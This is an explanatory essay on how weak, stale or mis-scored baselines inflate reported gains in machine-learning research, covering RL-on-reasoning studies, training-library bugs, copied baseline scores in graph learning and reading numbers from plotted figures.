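In the comments on the essay, a reader who had checked the figures for *Spurious Rewards* objected that 49% seemed quite believable, because the Qwen2.5-Math technical report gave the base model 55.4% with four worked examples in the prompt. The essay's authors replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH test set, whereas their 64.3% was for MATH-500, the benchmark *Spurious Rewards* had used. Another comment added that *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo* reported 64.8% and 63.6% for the same model on MATH-500.

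The answer is right that the two scores are not directly comparable, but the choice of questions probably explains only a small part of the 8.9-point gap. If the 500 questions are a random sample of the full set, the standard error at this level of accuracy is about 2.2 points. Differences in prompts and other settings are a more likely explanation.

The reader's second objection was more serious. The essay showed that better scoring could raise the base model's score by about 15 points, but the trained models had not been tested with it, and it might raise their scores just as much. The table shows both possibilities for the model trained with random rewards.

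| | Scores in *Spurious Rewards* | If better scoring helps both models equally | If it helps only the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 49% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Trained model | about 70% | about 86% | about 70% |
| Gain | 21 points | 21 points | 6 points |

An equal rise seems unlikely, because it would put the model trained with correct rewards at about 93%, ten points above the score that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. But a smaller rise is quite possible, so 6 points is not a reliable estimate of the gain either.

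The essay's authors agreed that ideally somebody would retest all the models under one set-up, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The reader concluded that the seven papers offered too little evidence for confidence in their claims, which is a weaker verdict than calling the claims wrong. The authors accepted this summary.

To settle whether a weakened baseline inflated a reported gain, researchers would need to score both the base model and the trained model under the original settings and again under better ones. If they only want to check whether the scoring program missed correct answers, they can re-score stored outputs. Changing the prompt, temperature or output limit changes what the model writes, so they need the trained weights to test those settings. They should also look for good settings separately for each model, using questions outside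 the test.

### Tests of both models

Some of this evidence comes from later studies. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested base models and their instruction-tuned versions on MATH-500 with and without a chat template, the standard markup that separates the user's words from the model's. For each question, it averaged the scores of 16 answers.

| Model | With chat template | Without chat template |
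|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 48.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 38.2% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 73.7% | 74.9% |

The template lowered the base models' scores by 20 and 28 points but hardly affected the instruction-tuned versions, which had learned to use it. For the mathematics model, the extra training appears to add 33 points with the template and 13 without it. Better settings can therefore raise one score more than the other. These instruction-tuned models are not from the seven papers, but RL with a template would also give a model practice in using it.

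Wu, Zhang and colleagues also repeated the *Spurious Rewards* training and found that most of the apparent gain only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the level the base model reached without a template. They attribute the success of random rewards mainly to contamination. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, the base model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised, correct rewards produced steady gains and random ones did not.

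*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, October version) measures how much of its reported gain came from format. Training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training the model with a reward for any answer the scoring program could read, right or wrong, raised the score to 65.0%, which leaves 8.6 of the 37.6 points for everything beyond format.

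They also put a training problem into the prompt as a worked example, with a solution the model had generated, and left the weights unchanged.

| Model | Base model, no example | Base model, one example in the prompt | RL on the same example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 59.0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 75.4% | 79.2% |

With the better prompt, the larger model gains only 3.8 points from RL instead of 28.2. This prompt is close to the free baseline that Chandak and colleagues asked for, although finding it took some effort. The team had selected its example for usefulness in training, and four standard examples from Qwen's developers raised the larger model's score only to 59.2%.

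Faulty answer parsing does not explain the low starting score in this case. When Wang, Yang and colleagues used another language model to check whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, the 1.5-billion-parameter base model's accuracy was 35.8%, almost the same as the 36.0% from the usual scoring program. The base model often failed to reach an answer, and about 40% of its responses on MATH-500 ended in repetition.

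### When the answer is in the wrong place

Parsing can matter much more on other benchmarks. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) used different scoring programs to re-score the same stored outputs from base models and their RL-trained versions. All the RL training was on mathematics, where models usually write the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box. The main tests were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge.

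On ARC-Challenge, one of these benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B might end with a sentence naming option B as the correct answer, while the trained model put the letter B in a box. A program that reads only boxed answers marks the first response wrong and the second right, and it measured a gain of 30.6 points from RL. On the same outputs, Lyu's program, which accepts a clearly stated answer in either form, measured a gain of 9.8 points. Another public program, which also looks for letters in the text, measured a gain of only 1.0 point.

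Lyu calls the difference between the first two figures the format gain:

format gain = gain with the original program − gain with a program that reads both forms

Here the format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points. Over four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with Lyu's program, so the format gain was 18.5 points, or 82% of the total. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, the format gain was 77% of the total.

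These results show that a better program can raise the base model's score much more than the trained model's, which answers the reader's objection for one kind of error. They do not measure the true size of any published gain. Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some programs to benchmarks that the programs' makers do not use them for. The pattern also varied between models and tasks. For one pair of models with 32 billion parameters, the format gain was only 2% of the total, with wide uncertainty. On MATH-500 it was close to zero for the programs that read only boxed answers, because both models nearly always boxed theirs.

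Poor scoring settings do not explain every puzzling result in this field. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training on one example or with inaccurate rewards helps mainly when the base model is already strong at the task, while ordinary RL also works on harder tasks. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the debate about random rewards as still open. Possible explanations include contamination and a side effect of the training algorithm that reinforces the model's existing tendencies.

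### Gradients that never reached the optimizer

A bug in the training code changes what a model learns, rather than hiding what it has learned as poor scoring settings do. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, April 2026) traced the weak baselines in several papers to two such bugs.

The usual way to train a reasoning model is SFT followed by RL. Mixed-policy methods combine the two in one stage. LUFFY, for example, adds expert solutions to the model's own attempts during RL, and HPT switches to SFT on problems where all of the model's attempts fail. The papers introducing these and similar methods reported better results than SFT alone or SFT followed by RL.

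The first bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. A batch of examples often doesn't fit into a graphics processor's memory, so the software divides it into k micro-batches. It calculates a gradient for each one, which indicates how to change the weights, and adds the gradients together before making a single update:

g = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k

To save GPU memory, DeepSpeed can copy gradients to the CPU and run the optimizer there. A code change in September 2024 misplaced the copying step, so it ran only after the first micro-batch. Gradients from the later micro-batches accumulated on the GPU, but the optimizer never used them. With eight micro-batches, seven-eighths of the examples in each batch would have no effect on the update. The bug was easy to miss because training ran without an error message. The fix moved the copying step so that it runs after every micro-batch.

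The second bug affected how OpenRLHF, a training package that uses DeepSpeed, averaged the loss. Suppose mini-batch j contains n_j tokens with a total loss of S_j, and there are m mini-batches. The correct average gives every token equal weight, while the faulty one gives every mini-batch equal weight:

correct loss = (S₁ + … + S_m) / (n₁ + … + n_m)

faulty loss = (S₁/n₁ + … + S_m/n_m) / m

If one mini-batch has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1.0 and another has 4,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.5, the correct loss is 0.60. The faulty formula gives 0.75 because it weights the two mini-batches equally, so each token in the short one counts four times as much as a token in the long one. The formula came from pre-training code, where all mini-batches contain the same number of tokens and both methods give the same result. In SFT, solutions vary in length, so the results almost always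 differ.

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT three times with each combination of fixes. They also trained it with verl, a separate package that does not use DeepSpeed. The average score covers five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

| Training code | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 25.8 | 85.9 | 48.3 |
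| Loss fixed | 28.7 | 85.5 | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 35.1 | 88.6 | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 34.9 | 89.7 | 54.0 |
| verl | 33.6 | 90.0 | 53.8 |

The optimizer bug accounts for most of the 5.7-point difference. The close match between the repaired code and verl is good evidence that no other large fault remains, since two separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same mistake.

The optimizer bug weakened only the baselines because the research teams had trained the SFT baselines with packages that rely on DeepSpeed but built the mixed-policy methods in verl. The loss bug also affected early versions of verl, and Limozin and colleagues had to correct it in their own runs of two mixed-policy methods.

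One competitor, SRFT, had a weak SFT baseline because of tuning rather than either bug. The baseline used a learning rate ten times lower than in the other papers, a larger batch and a different schedule. It averaged 48.3 on the same six benchmarks, while SFT with the other papers' settings averaged 53.8. Against that stronger baseline, SRFT's lead shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.1.

### The corrected comparison

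After repairing the baseline, Limozin and colleagues added 500 steps of RL and compared the result with five mixed-policy methods. All the methods started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same training data. The first column of scores averages six mathematics benchmarks. The second averages three science and general knowledge benchmarks that are out of distribution, meaning they differ in kind from the training data.

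| Method | Mathematics | Out of distribution | Where the scores come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | New runs |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | Its own paper |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | Its own paper |
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 52.4 | New runs |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | Its own paper |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | Its own paper |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | New run |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | New run |

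SFT followed by RL leads SRFT by 3.8 points on mathematics, but SRFT is 2.6 points ahead out of distribution. With Llama 3.1 8B, a model with much less mathematics in its pre-training, SFT followed by RL averages 43.7 on five mathematics benchmarks, 22.2 points more than HPT, the best competitor.

The correction also has a weakness, because it compares new runs with several competitors' published scores. The team did rerun LUFFY and ReLIFT, and both scored lower in mathematics than their published results. LUFFY's score fell by 3.8 points, as much as the whole lead over SRFT. ReLIFT's average fell from 52.3 to 50.3 on the five of the six benchmarks for which its paper gives scores.

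These losses have two possible explanations. The new test set-up may be stricter, in which case it also lowers the score of SFT followed by RL, and comparing that score with published ones understates its lead. Or the team may have reproduced the competing methods poorly, which would make the new runs unfair to them. Each of these re-runs used only one seed. The safest comparison for LUFFY and ReLIFT uses their higher published scores, and they still trail SFT followed by RL by about 7 points on mathematics.

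The 3.8-point lead of SFT followed by RL over SRFT is less secure, because nobody in this comparison ran SRFT under the same conditions, and a modest difference in testing could change the size of the lead. Chance variation among the three runs of SFT followed by RL is a smaller concern, since their standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

A change of prompt also complicates the Llama comparison. Earlier papers used a simplified prompt because, they reported, Llama could not follow the full one. Limozin and colleagues found that it could after correctly working SFT, and used the full prompt. This may have lowered the scores in the new Llama runs of LUFFY and ReLIFT, which have no separate SFT stage to prepare the model for that prompt. However, the other three methods scored only 16.2 to 21.5 with the simplified prompt, so the choice of prompt is unlikely to explain a lead of 22.2 points.

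Differences in computation don't explain the results either, at least for LUFFY and ReLIFT. With the full 500 steps of RL, the whole procedure needs roughly twice as much computation as LUFFY by the paper's count. But a shorter version with only 50 steps and a higher learning rate needs about half as much as LUFFY, and it still averages 55.6 on mathematics.

The corrected results undermine the claim that mixed-policy methods can replace SFT followed by RL for mathematics. They do not show whether a mixed-policy stage would help a model that has already had sound SFT. Neither Limozin and colleagues nor the papers they examined tested that combination, and those papers present their methods as alternatives to SFT followed by RL.

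## Baseline scores copied from earlier papers

Limozin and colleagues could report either 50.1 for LUFFY, the score in its own paper, or 46.3, the score from their new run. Anyone adding a baseline to a results table has to choose between copying a score and rerunning the method. A copied score reflects the original team's tuning, but that team may have used different data or scoring settings. Rerunning the baseline under matching conditions avoids this problem, but the people running it may know the method poorly and have little reason to tune it well.

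### Copying a score or running the baseline again

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020. Few papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier work before 2015, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020.

Nearly all of these papers use BLEU, a metric based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. The score depends on how the software splits text into words and treats capital letters and punctuation. Marie and colleagues processed the output of one Japanese-to-English system in six ways, and its BLEU score ranged from 25.5 to 27.8. They say most papers would treat a lead of 1.1 points as a real improvement.

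Training data can matter even more. Researchers often drop very long sentences before training and rarely mention it. When the team lowered the sentence limit from 120 tokens to 60, an English-to-German system's score fell from 30.9 to 26.6. They advise authors to avoid copied scores, or at least to compare them only with scores computed in exactly the same way.

Baseline scores from new runs can also be wrong. BERT4Rec predicts which item a user will choose next, and its original paper reported that it beat an older model, SASRec, on all four datasets tested. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (Petrov and Macdonald, 2022) collected 134 comparisons of the two models from 40 later papers. BERT4Rec won 86, lost 32 and tied 16.

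"A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation" traced much of the disagreement between published BERT4Rec results to poorly trained copies of the model. With its default settings, the original code stops training far too early, and it needed up to 30 times as much training to match the published results. On one dataset of film ratings, four implementations with default settings scored between 0.055 and 0.156 on the same metric. A paper that used the weakest of them as its baseline would have reported about a third of the score the strongest one reached. Copying the original score would not always have helped, because the 40 papers reviewed used different metrics and test procedures.

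A copied score is better evidence than a new run when the data and scoring match and the score comes from people who tried hard to make the method work. A score from a paper that used the method only as a baseline may reflect very little tuning. A new run is better when the scoring is unclear, the data have changed or better settings have been found since, provided that it includes a proper search for settings.

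Reporting both numbers lets readers check one against the other.

| New run compared with the published score | Likely reasons | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| About equal | The conditions match and the new run is sound | Use either score |
| Lower | Poor tuning, or a stricter test | Look for the cause, and state the gain over both scores |
| Higher | The published score is stale, or the new test is easier | Use the new run |

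Readers can do this only if they know which scores were copied. Türkoğlu proposes that researchers reporting on language models re-run competitors under one set-up and mark any copied scores. Some papers don't mark them. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* describes one whose baseline results exactly match an earlier paper's on all nine datasets the two share. The later paper says it uses the same datasets but doesn't mention copying the results.

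### Collecting 27,723 results from 885 papers

Finding out how often baseline scores are stale requires comparing each one with every score published earlier for the same method. Ritzert (2026) did this in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* for models that learn from graphs, which are networks of connected items such as the atoms of a molecule or papers that cite each other. The November paper covers 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers, as of 15 October 2026.

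Language models did the extraction:

1. Starting from a few well-known papers, the software followed citations in both directions. A language model read each title and abstract and kept the papers on graph learning.
2. A second model, Gemma 4, read the introduction, the experiment section and the outline of each table to work out which table held results for which dataset.
3. The same model extracted the scores for one dataset at a time. It skipped experiments that remove parts of a method, and the software rejected results for a different task or an unusual setting.

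Ritzert then looked for baselines with a significantly better score for the same method in another paper. If both papers gave a standard deviation, the comparison used Welch's t-test, which allows the two results to have different amounts of variation. For scores a and b with standard deviations s_a and s_b over n_a and n_b runs, the test divides the difference by its standard error:

t = (a − b) / √(s_a²/n_a + s_b²/n_b)

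A difference counted as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. When a paper did not give the number of runs, the calculation used four. If only one paper gave a standard deviation, the other paper's score had to fall outside the first's 95% confidence interval. If neither did, any difference counted as significant.

By this test, 67.1% of the papers included at least one result for which another paper had already published a significantly better value. The problem was especially common on some datasets, such as Amazon-ratings, where models predict product ratings and 45% of results tables contained drastically low baselines.

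### Two-thirds of papers but one-sixth of results

Better values had already been published for only 16.8% of the individual results when their paper came out. The share rises to 24.8% if better values published later also count.

The two rates differ so much because a single stale result is enough to count a paper. If each result had a 16.8% chance of being stale, independently of the others, the chance that a paper with k comparable results contained at least one would be

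1 − (1 − 0.168)^k

This reaches 67% with only six results. The papers average 31 results each, although some of these have nothing to be compared with, such as the first score for a new method. With 31 independent comparisons, nearly every paper would contain a stale result. About a third contain none, so either the stale results must be concentrated in certain papers or many papers have few results that can be compared.

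A stale baseline also doesn't necessarily affect a paper's main claim. If the baseline is still behind the strongest competitor after correction, the new method's lead over that competitor stays the same. The 67.1% is therefore not the share of papers with exaggerated gains.

Ritzert measures how much a correction matters with the formula

severity = |reported score − best published score for the method| / |reported score − best score for any method|

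Suppose a paper reports 60 for an old method and 70 for its own new one, but an earlier paper got 68 with the old method. The best score for any method on that dataset is 72. The severity is |60 − 68| / |60 − 72| = 8/12, or 67%, which means that correcting the old method's score from 60 to 68 moves it two-thirds of the way to the best score. The correction also cuts the new method's gain from 10 points to 2.

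In 38.5% of the stale cases, the severity was at least one half. But severity is a ratio, so it can be high even when the error is tiny. If the reported score were 71.8 and the best published score were 71.9, the severity would also be one half, even though the scores differ by only 0.1 points.

### Which errors raise or lower these rates

In a check on ten papers, 99.2% of the results the software extracted were correct after rows already known to be incompatible were removed, but it found only 63.9% of the results it should have found. It also needs a paper's source files, which the preprint server has for only about 80% of papers at three large conferences. A missing result can be a stale baseline or the better score that would show a baseline was stale, so these gaps probably make the rates too low.

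Other choices make the baseline scores too high. The software treats "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)" as one method. The graph convolutional network (GCN) is a standard simple model, but researchers often keep the name when they add connections or information about each node's position. A better "GCN" score may therefore belong to a somewhat different model.

The test also doesn't correct for multiple comparisons. If it wrongly flagged 3% of results at random, that would add at most 3 points to the rate for individual results, but a paper with 30 comparable results would have a 60% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.97³⁰). The 16.8% rate for results is therefore much more trustworthy than the 67.1% rate for papers. About one paper in five still gives no standard deviations, and the rule for those papers adds further false alarms.

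Always using the best published value also introduces the winner's curse. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) gives the example of 1,000 programs that each guess 20 tosses of a fair coin. There is an 18% chance that at least one gets 18 or more right.

If 20 teams run one method equally well and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Next to that score, an ordinary, correct baseline looks somewhat out of date. A t-test allows for variation between runs, but not for the comparison score being the highest of many. The highest score may also come from a team with an easier data split or a scoring mistake.

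These biases probably don't explain the whole pattern, because many of the gaps are large. The study also found cases where an old method beats every newer one. One example comes from Cornell, a small dataset of linked web pages. In 57.3% of the papers that use it, every graph-based result is worse than the best published result for a plain neural network that ignores the links. Some of those papers came out before that result, so they could not have included it.

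### The Long Range Graph Benchmark

Re-running the baselines avoids most of these uncertainties, and one such re-run changed the apparent ranking of two families of models. In a message-passing network, such as GCN, each node updates its information from its direct neighbours, so a signal needs many layers to cross a large graph. A graph transformer lets each node use information from every other node directly, but takes more computation. *Long Range Graph Benchmark* (2022) introduced five datasets meant to require information from distant nodes, and transformers did much better on them than message-passing networks.

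Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023), in *Where Did the Gap Go?*, suspected that the older networks had poor settings. They tuned three of these networks and GPS, a leading transformer, in the same way, within the benchmark's limit of 500,000 parameters. They varied one setting at a time, chose the best configuration on validation data and averaged the final results over four seeds. Two of the datasets contain peptides (short chains of amino acids). Models predict a peptide's function in one, scored by average precision, and properties of its structure in the other, scored by prediction error.

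| Model | Function, published | Function, re-tuned | Structure error, published | Structure error, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.30 | 68.60 | 0.3496 | 0.2460 |
| GINE | 54.98 | 66.21 | 0.3547 | 0.2473 |
| GatedGCN | 60.69 | 67.65 | 0.3357 | 0.2477 |
| GPS (transformer) | 65.35 | 65.34 | 0.2500 | 0.2509 |

On the function task, the transformer, GPS, went from leading GCN by 6.05 points to trailing it by 3.26. GPS's own score hardly changed, so the published scores had understated only its competitors' performance.

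Most of the improvement came from changing the prediction head, the last part of the network, which produces its answer. Replacing the original single linear layer with a two-layer head, and changing nothing else, removed almost the whole gap on the structure task. Tönshoff and colleagues also rebuilt GCN's skip connections, which carry information past a layer, because the original ones may have hindered training.

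On two datasets made from photographs, re-tuning helped both the older networks and the transformer, and the transformer stayed ahead. Its lead over GatedGCN shrank from 8.75 to 5.60 points on one dataset and grew from 7.71 to 9.62 on the other. It is fair to conclude that the published baselines exaggerated the transformer's advantage on some tasks, but that some of the advantage was real.

Copying scores is also risky on the fifth dataset, where the task is to find pairs of atoms that are close together in space but far apart in the molecule's network. A model scores well if it ranks a correct partner near the top of a list. The 2022 paper describes removing the other correct partners from the list first, but its code left them in. For the same GCN predictions, the score was 34.24 with the original code and 36.31 with the rule as described. It rose to 45.26 when the team also stopped atoms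 from being paired with themselves. Anyone who copied an old score and used corrected code for a new model would have gained about two points from the scoring alone.

Some later papers still used the old baseline scores. *GRAMA* (2025) presents an addition to existing graph networks and reports that it raises GCN by more than 11 points on the peptide function task, from 59.30 to 70.93. Its appendix lists the re-tuned GCN at 68.60, which would reduce the gain to 2.33 points. In *TANGO* (2025), a similar addition raises GatedGCN from 58.64 to 68.92 in the main table, a gain of 10.28 points. The appendix lists the re-tuned GatedGCN at 67.65, which would reduce the gain to 1.27 points.

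The older scores would be a defensible baseline if the new models used the same simple head and changed nothing else. Even then, readers need to know that a better head alone gives most of the same improvement. Printing both baseline scores helps only if the claimed gain accounts for both.

Later work also questions whether the peptide tasks measure what they were meant to. *Molecular Fingerprints Are Strong Models for Peptide Function Prediction* (2025) tested models based on small fragments of each molecule. These fragments contain no information about distant connections, yet one of the models beat the best long-range network on the function task by 1.5 points.

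Ritzert, who also worked on the 2023 re-run, finds that 75.0% of stale results on the Long Range Graph Benchmark have a severity of at least 0.5, compared with 26.2% on citation datasets. Across the whole leaderboard, message-passing networks now have the best score on 47.2% of datasets and transformers on 39.1%, with ties shared.

### Why the largest gains have the weakest baselines

Stale baselines do the most harm when researchers use them to decide which results to keep. In the search by Vysyaraju and colleagues, for example, an apparent gain of 9.0 points over stored accuracies became a loss of 3.9 points.

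The search covered 25 image classifiers, and the team later retrained the baselines for 19 of them. On average, the stored accuracies were 12.8 points too low for the four classifiers that the search had selected as successes and 1.4 points too high for 13 that it had not. The search had therefore selected classifiers whose stored baselines were too low, although the stored baselines were not too low in general.

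An apparent gain is the sum of two parts:

apparent gain = real gain + amount by which the stored baseline is too low

Suppose five recipes have no effect, but their stored baselines are too low by 8, 3, 0, −3 and −8 points. The apparent gains will equal these errors, so a search that keeps the largest gain will choose the first recipe only because its baseline is the furthest below the true score. Real gains make the selection less misleading, but only if they vary more than the errors do.

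Vysyaraju and colleagues fitted a line to their results, here in percentage points:

gain over retrained baseline = 0.214 × gain over stored baseline − 1.9

Each additional point of apparent gain came with only about a fifth of a point of real gain (a slope of 0.214). If the real gains and the baseline errors are independent, this slope equals the real gains' share of the variance in the apparent gains, and baseline errors account for the other 79% or so. The correlation between real and apparent gains should then be √0.214, or 0.46. The measured correlation was 0.43, so this explanation fits well.

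The line predicts individual results poorly. For an apparent gain of 9.0 points, it predicts a real gain of about zero, but the measured result was −3.9. It is also based on only 19 retrained baselines from one collection, and the team advises others to recalibrate it for their own collections.

The same selection can happen without an automated search. If a team tries its method on ten benchmarks with copied baselines and emphasises the three largest gains, it will tend to pick benchmarks where the copied scores are too low. If retraining every baseline is impractical, the team can retrain those behind its largest gains. In the vision study, four new training runs would have been enough to show that the successes were not real.

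## Results read from figures

A team can copy a baseline score only if it has been published as a number. Many results appear only as bars or curves, so a researcher who wants to compare a new method with them has to estimate the numbers from the plot. Asking the original authors for the data is better, but this often fails. In *EasyNData*, which describes a small program for reading plots, Uwer (2007) mentions people who have left the field, lost data files and researchers who don't like talking to each other.

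Reading values from a plotted figure is called digitisation. It adds reading error to a reported gain. This is often the easiest part of the error to estimate because it depends mainly on the size of the plot and the range of its axes.

### From a mark to a number

Digitisation has three steps:

1. Calibrate each axis by marking two points whose values are known, usually labelled ticks.
2. Locate the mark, such as the top of a bar or the centre of a dot.
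3. Convert the mark's position to a value.

If the ticks for the values v₁ and v₂ are at positions p₁ and p₂, a mark at position p on an ordinary (linear) axis has the value

v = v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) × (p − p₁)/(p₂ − p₁)

Suppose the tick for 0 is 50 pixels from the bottom of the image, the tick for 100 is at 450 pixels, and a bar ends at 370 pixels. Its value is 100 × 320/400 = 80. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, and the formula becomes

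v = v₁ × (v₂/v₁)^((p − p₁)/(p₂ − p₁))

A mark halfway between 1 and 100 on such an axis therefore has the value 10.

Uwer tested the program on a curve from a physics paper Uwer had co-written, so the original numbers were available. The test used a steep curve because a small horizontal error on such a curve causes a large vertical error.

| Horizontal position | Value read from the plot | Original value | Error |
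|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.480 | 5.506 | −0.47% |
| 1.0 | 2.293 | 2.303 | −0.43% |
| 3.1622 | 1.650 | 1.654 | −0.22% |
| 10.0 | 1.239 | 1.241 | −0.15% |

All four readings are too low. Independent mouse errors would probably have gone in both directions, so a shared cause, such as a slightly misplaced calibration point, is more likely. Averaging several readings made with the same calibration would not remove such an error.

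### How much a few pixels matter

On a linear axis, the reading error is the slip in pixels multiplied by the axis range and divided by the axis length in pixels. The table shows the error from a three-pixel slip on three axes.

| Axis | Length | Effect of a 3-pixel slip |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0 to 100 | 400 pixels | 0.75 points |
| Linear, 60 to 80 | 400 pixels | 0.15 points |
| Logarithmic | 200 pixels per factor of ten | about 3.5% of the value |

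The last number comes from 10^(3/200) = 1.035. An axis with a narrow range visually exaggerates differences, but it also lets readers recover the numbers more precisely.

If a researcher reads only the baseline's score from a plot, the full reading error carries over into the reported gain. On the first axis, a gain of 0.5 points could be entirely due to this error. If both scores come from the same plot, errors in opposite directions can add up to 1.5 points. Placing both calibration points too high by the same small amount shifts both of these scores equally, so the gap between them doesn't change.

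A misplaced calibration point can cause a larger error when the two points are close together. Suppose someone calibrates the first axis with the ticks for 0 and 25, which are 100 pixels apart, and places the upper point three pixels too high. A mark at 100 then reads as 100 × 100/103, or 97.1, an error of nearly 3 points. With the ticks for 0 and 100, the same slip would cause an error of at most 0.75 points.

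### Figures that store their coordinates

These calculations apply to pixel images such as JPEG and PNG files. Many papers instead contain vector figures, which are lists of drawing instructions with coordinates for every dot and line. PDF, EPS and SVG files can hold them. Hamlin (2022), in *Vector graphics extraction and analysis of electrical resistance data in Nature*, says that if a reader can select the text in a figure, it is probably a vector figure.

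Reading the coordinates from the file avoids the limited resolution of an image and the blurring caused by compression. It can also recover dots completely hidden beneath others. The reader still has to separate the data from other marks, since the sample symbols in a legend look just like data points in the file.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, work out how precise such a reading can be. Plotting software turns a value v into a position u = av + b, where a and b depend on the axis, and rounds u before saving it. If Δ is the size of the rounding step and ε is the relative error in the reader's estimates of a and b, then the error in the recovered value is at most about

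Δ/(2|a|) + ε(|v| + |b/a|)

The first term comes from the file and the second from the calibration. Suppose the axis from 0 to 100 is 400 units long and starts at position zero, so that a is 4 and b is 0. With six decimal places in the file, the first term is about 0.0000001 points. If the calibration error ε is 0.1%, the second term is 0.08 points for a score of 80. Calibration is therefore the main limit on accuracy, mostly because tick labels show rounded values.

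For published figures whose data were also available, the median error was about 0.09%. Sun and Xiao's program can also replot the recovered numbers with the same plotting software and compare the new coordinates with those in the original file. A match shows the program read the figure correctly, though the figure itself may still be wrong.

### How accurate people are

For pixel images, many researchers use WebPlotDigitizer, a program in which the user clicks on the axes and data points. In *Contextualizing the biological relevance of standardized high‐resolution respirometry to assess mitochondrial function*, a team used it to read 80 values from figures in its own earlier papers. The readings differed from the original measurements by 0.85% on average. An error of that size would be about 0.7 points on an accuracy of 80%.

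Hassini, Redondo-Iglesias and Venet (2026), in *Battery Second Life*, ran a similar check on their own earlier work and report exact agreement. They needed the program because only 7% of the 157 battery articles they reviewed shared raw data. They warn that the program may have missed some points in plots where marks overlap.

Digitising a figure does not take much experience. *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted* bases the conclusion in its title on results from four people of varying experience, who each had about an hour of training. But digitisation is not always this reliable. Carstensen (2026), in *PlotPick*, cites a study of figures from medical trials in which two people used a similar program, Plot Digitizer. Their readings agreed with the trial authors' data in 75% and 73% of cases, only somewhat better than the 66% and 69% they achieved by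 eye.

Researchers who validate a program on figures from their own papers know what each mark represents, which makes the task easier. Someone reading another team's learning curves may measure every point correctly and still misunderstand what the team plotted.

### Errors that precision cannot fix

Many papers smooth their learning curves to make them easier to read. A common method draws each point as 90% of the previous smoothed value plus 10% of the new measurement:

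s_t = 0.9 × s_(t−1) + 0.1 × y_t

If the true score y rises steadily by 0.1 points per measurement, the smoothed curve eventually lags nine measurements behind, so even a perfect reading of the curve's end understates the baseline by 0.9 points. If training has levelled off, the smoothing causes almost no error.

A reader can also take different scores from the same curve, such as the best or the final one. If a baseline peaks at 84 and finishes at 82, comparing its final score with the new method's best score makes the gain 2 points larger than comparing the two best scores, even if the reader measures every score exactly.

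Error bars are often hard to interpret because captions do not always define them. A bar that extends 1 point above and below the average of ten runs could show the standard deviation between runs, the standard error of the average or a 95% confidence interval.

| Meaning of the 1-point bar | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.32 |
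| 95% confidence interval | 1.4 | 0.44 |
| Standard error | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The standard error differs by a factor of three between the first and last rows, which can change whether a gain is significant under a test such as Welch's.

*Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2022) proposes storing the plotted numbers inside the figure, which would remove the reading error. But if the figure shows a smoothed curve, the stored values would be smoothed too.

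### Recovering the Chinchilla data

The best-known use of digitisation in machine learning concerns the Chinchilla scaling law, the source of the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published it in 2022 after training more than 400 language models. The law predicts a model's final loss L from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

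L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. Of the other two terms, one shrinks as the model grows and the other as it trains on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance between N and D in three ways. Approach 3 fitted this formula directly, and its result differed from those of the other two.

In the Epoch AI study *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) set out to repeat the fit. They did not have a table of the training runs, so they took the data from a vector figure in the original paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size (N) and its training computation. The number of training tokens (D) follows from these, since the computation is roughly 6 × N × D.

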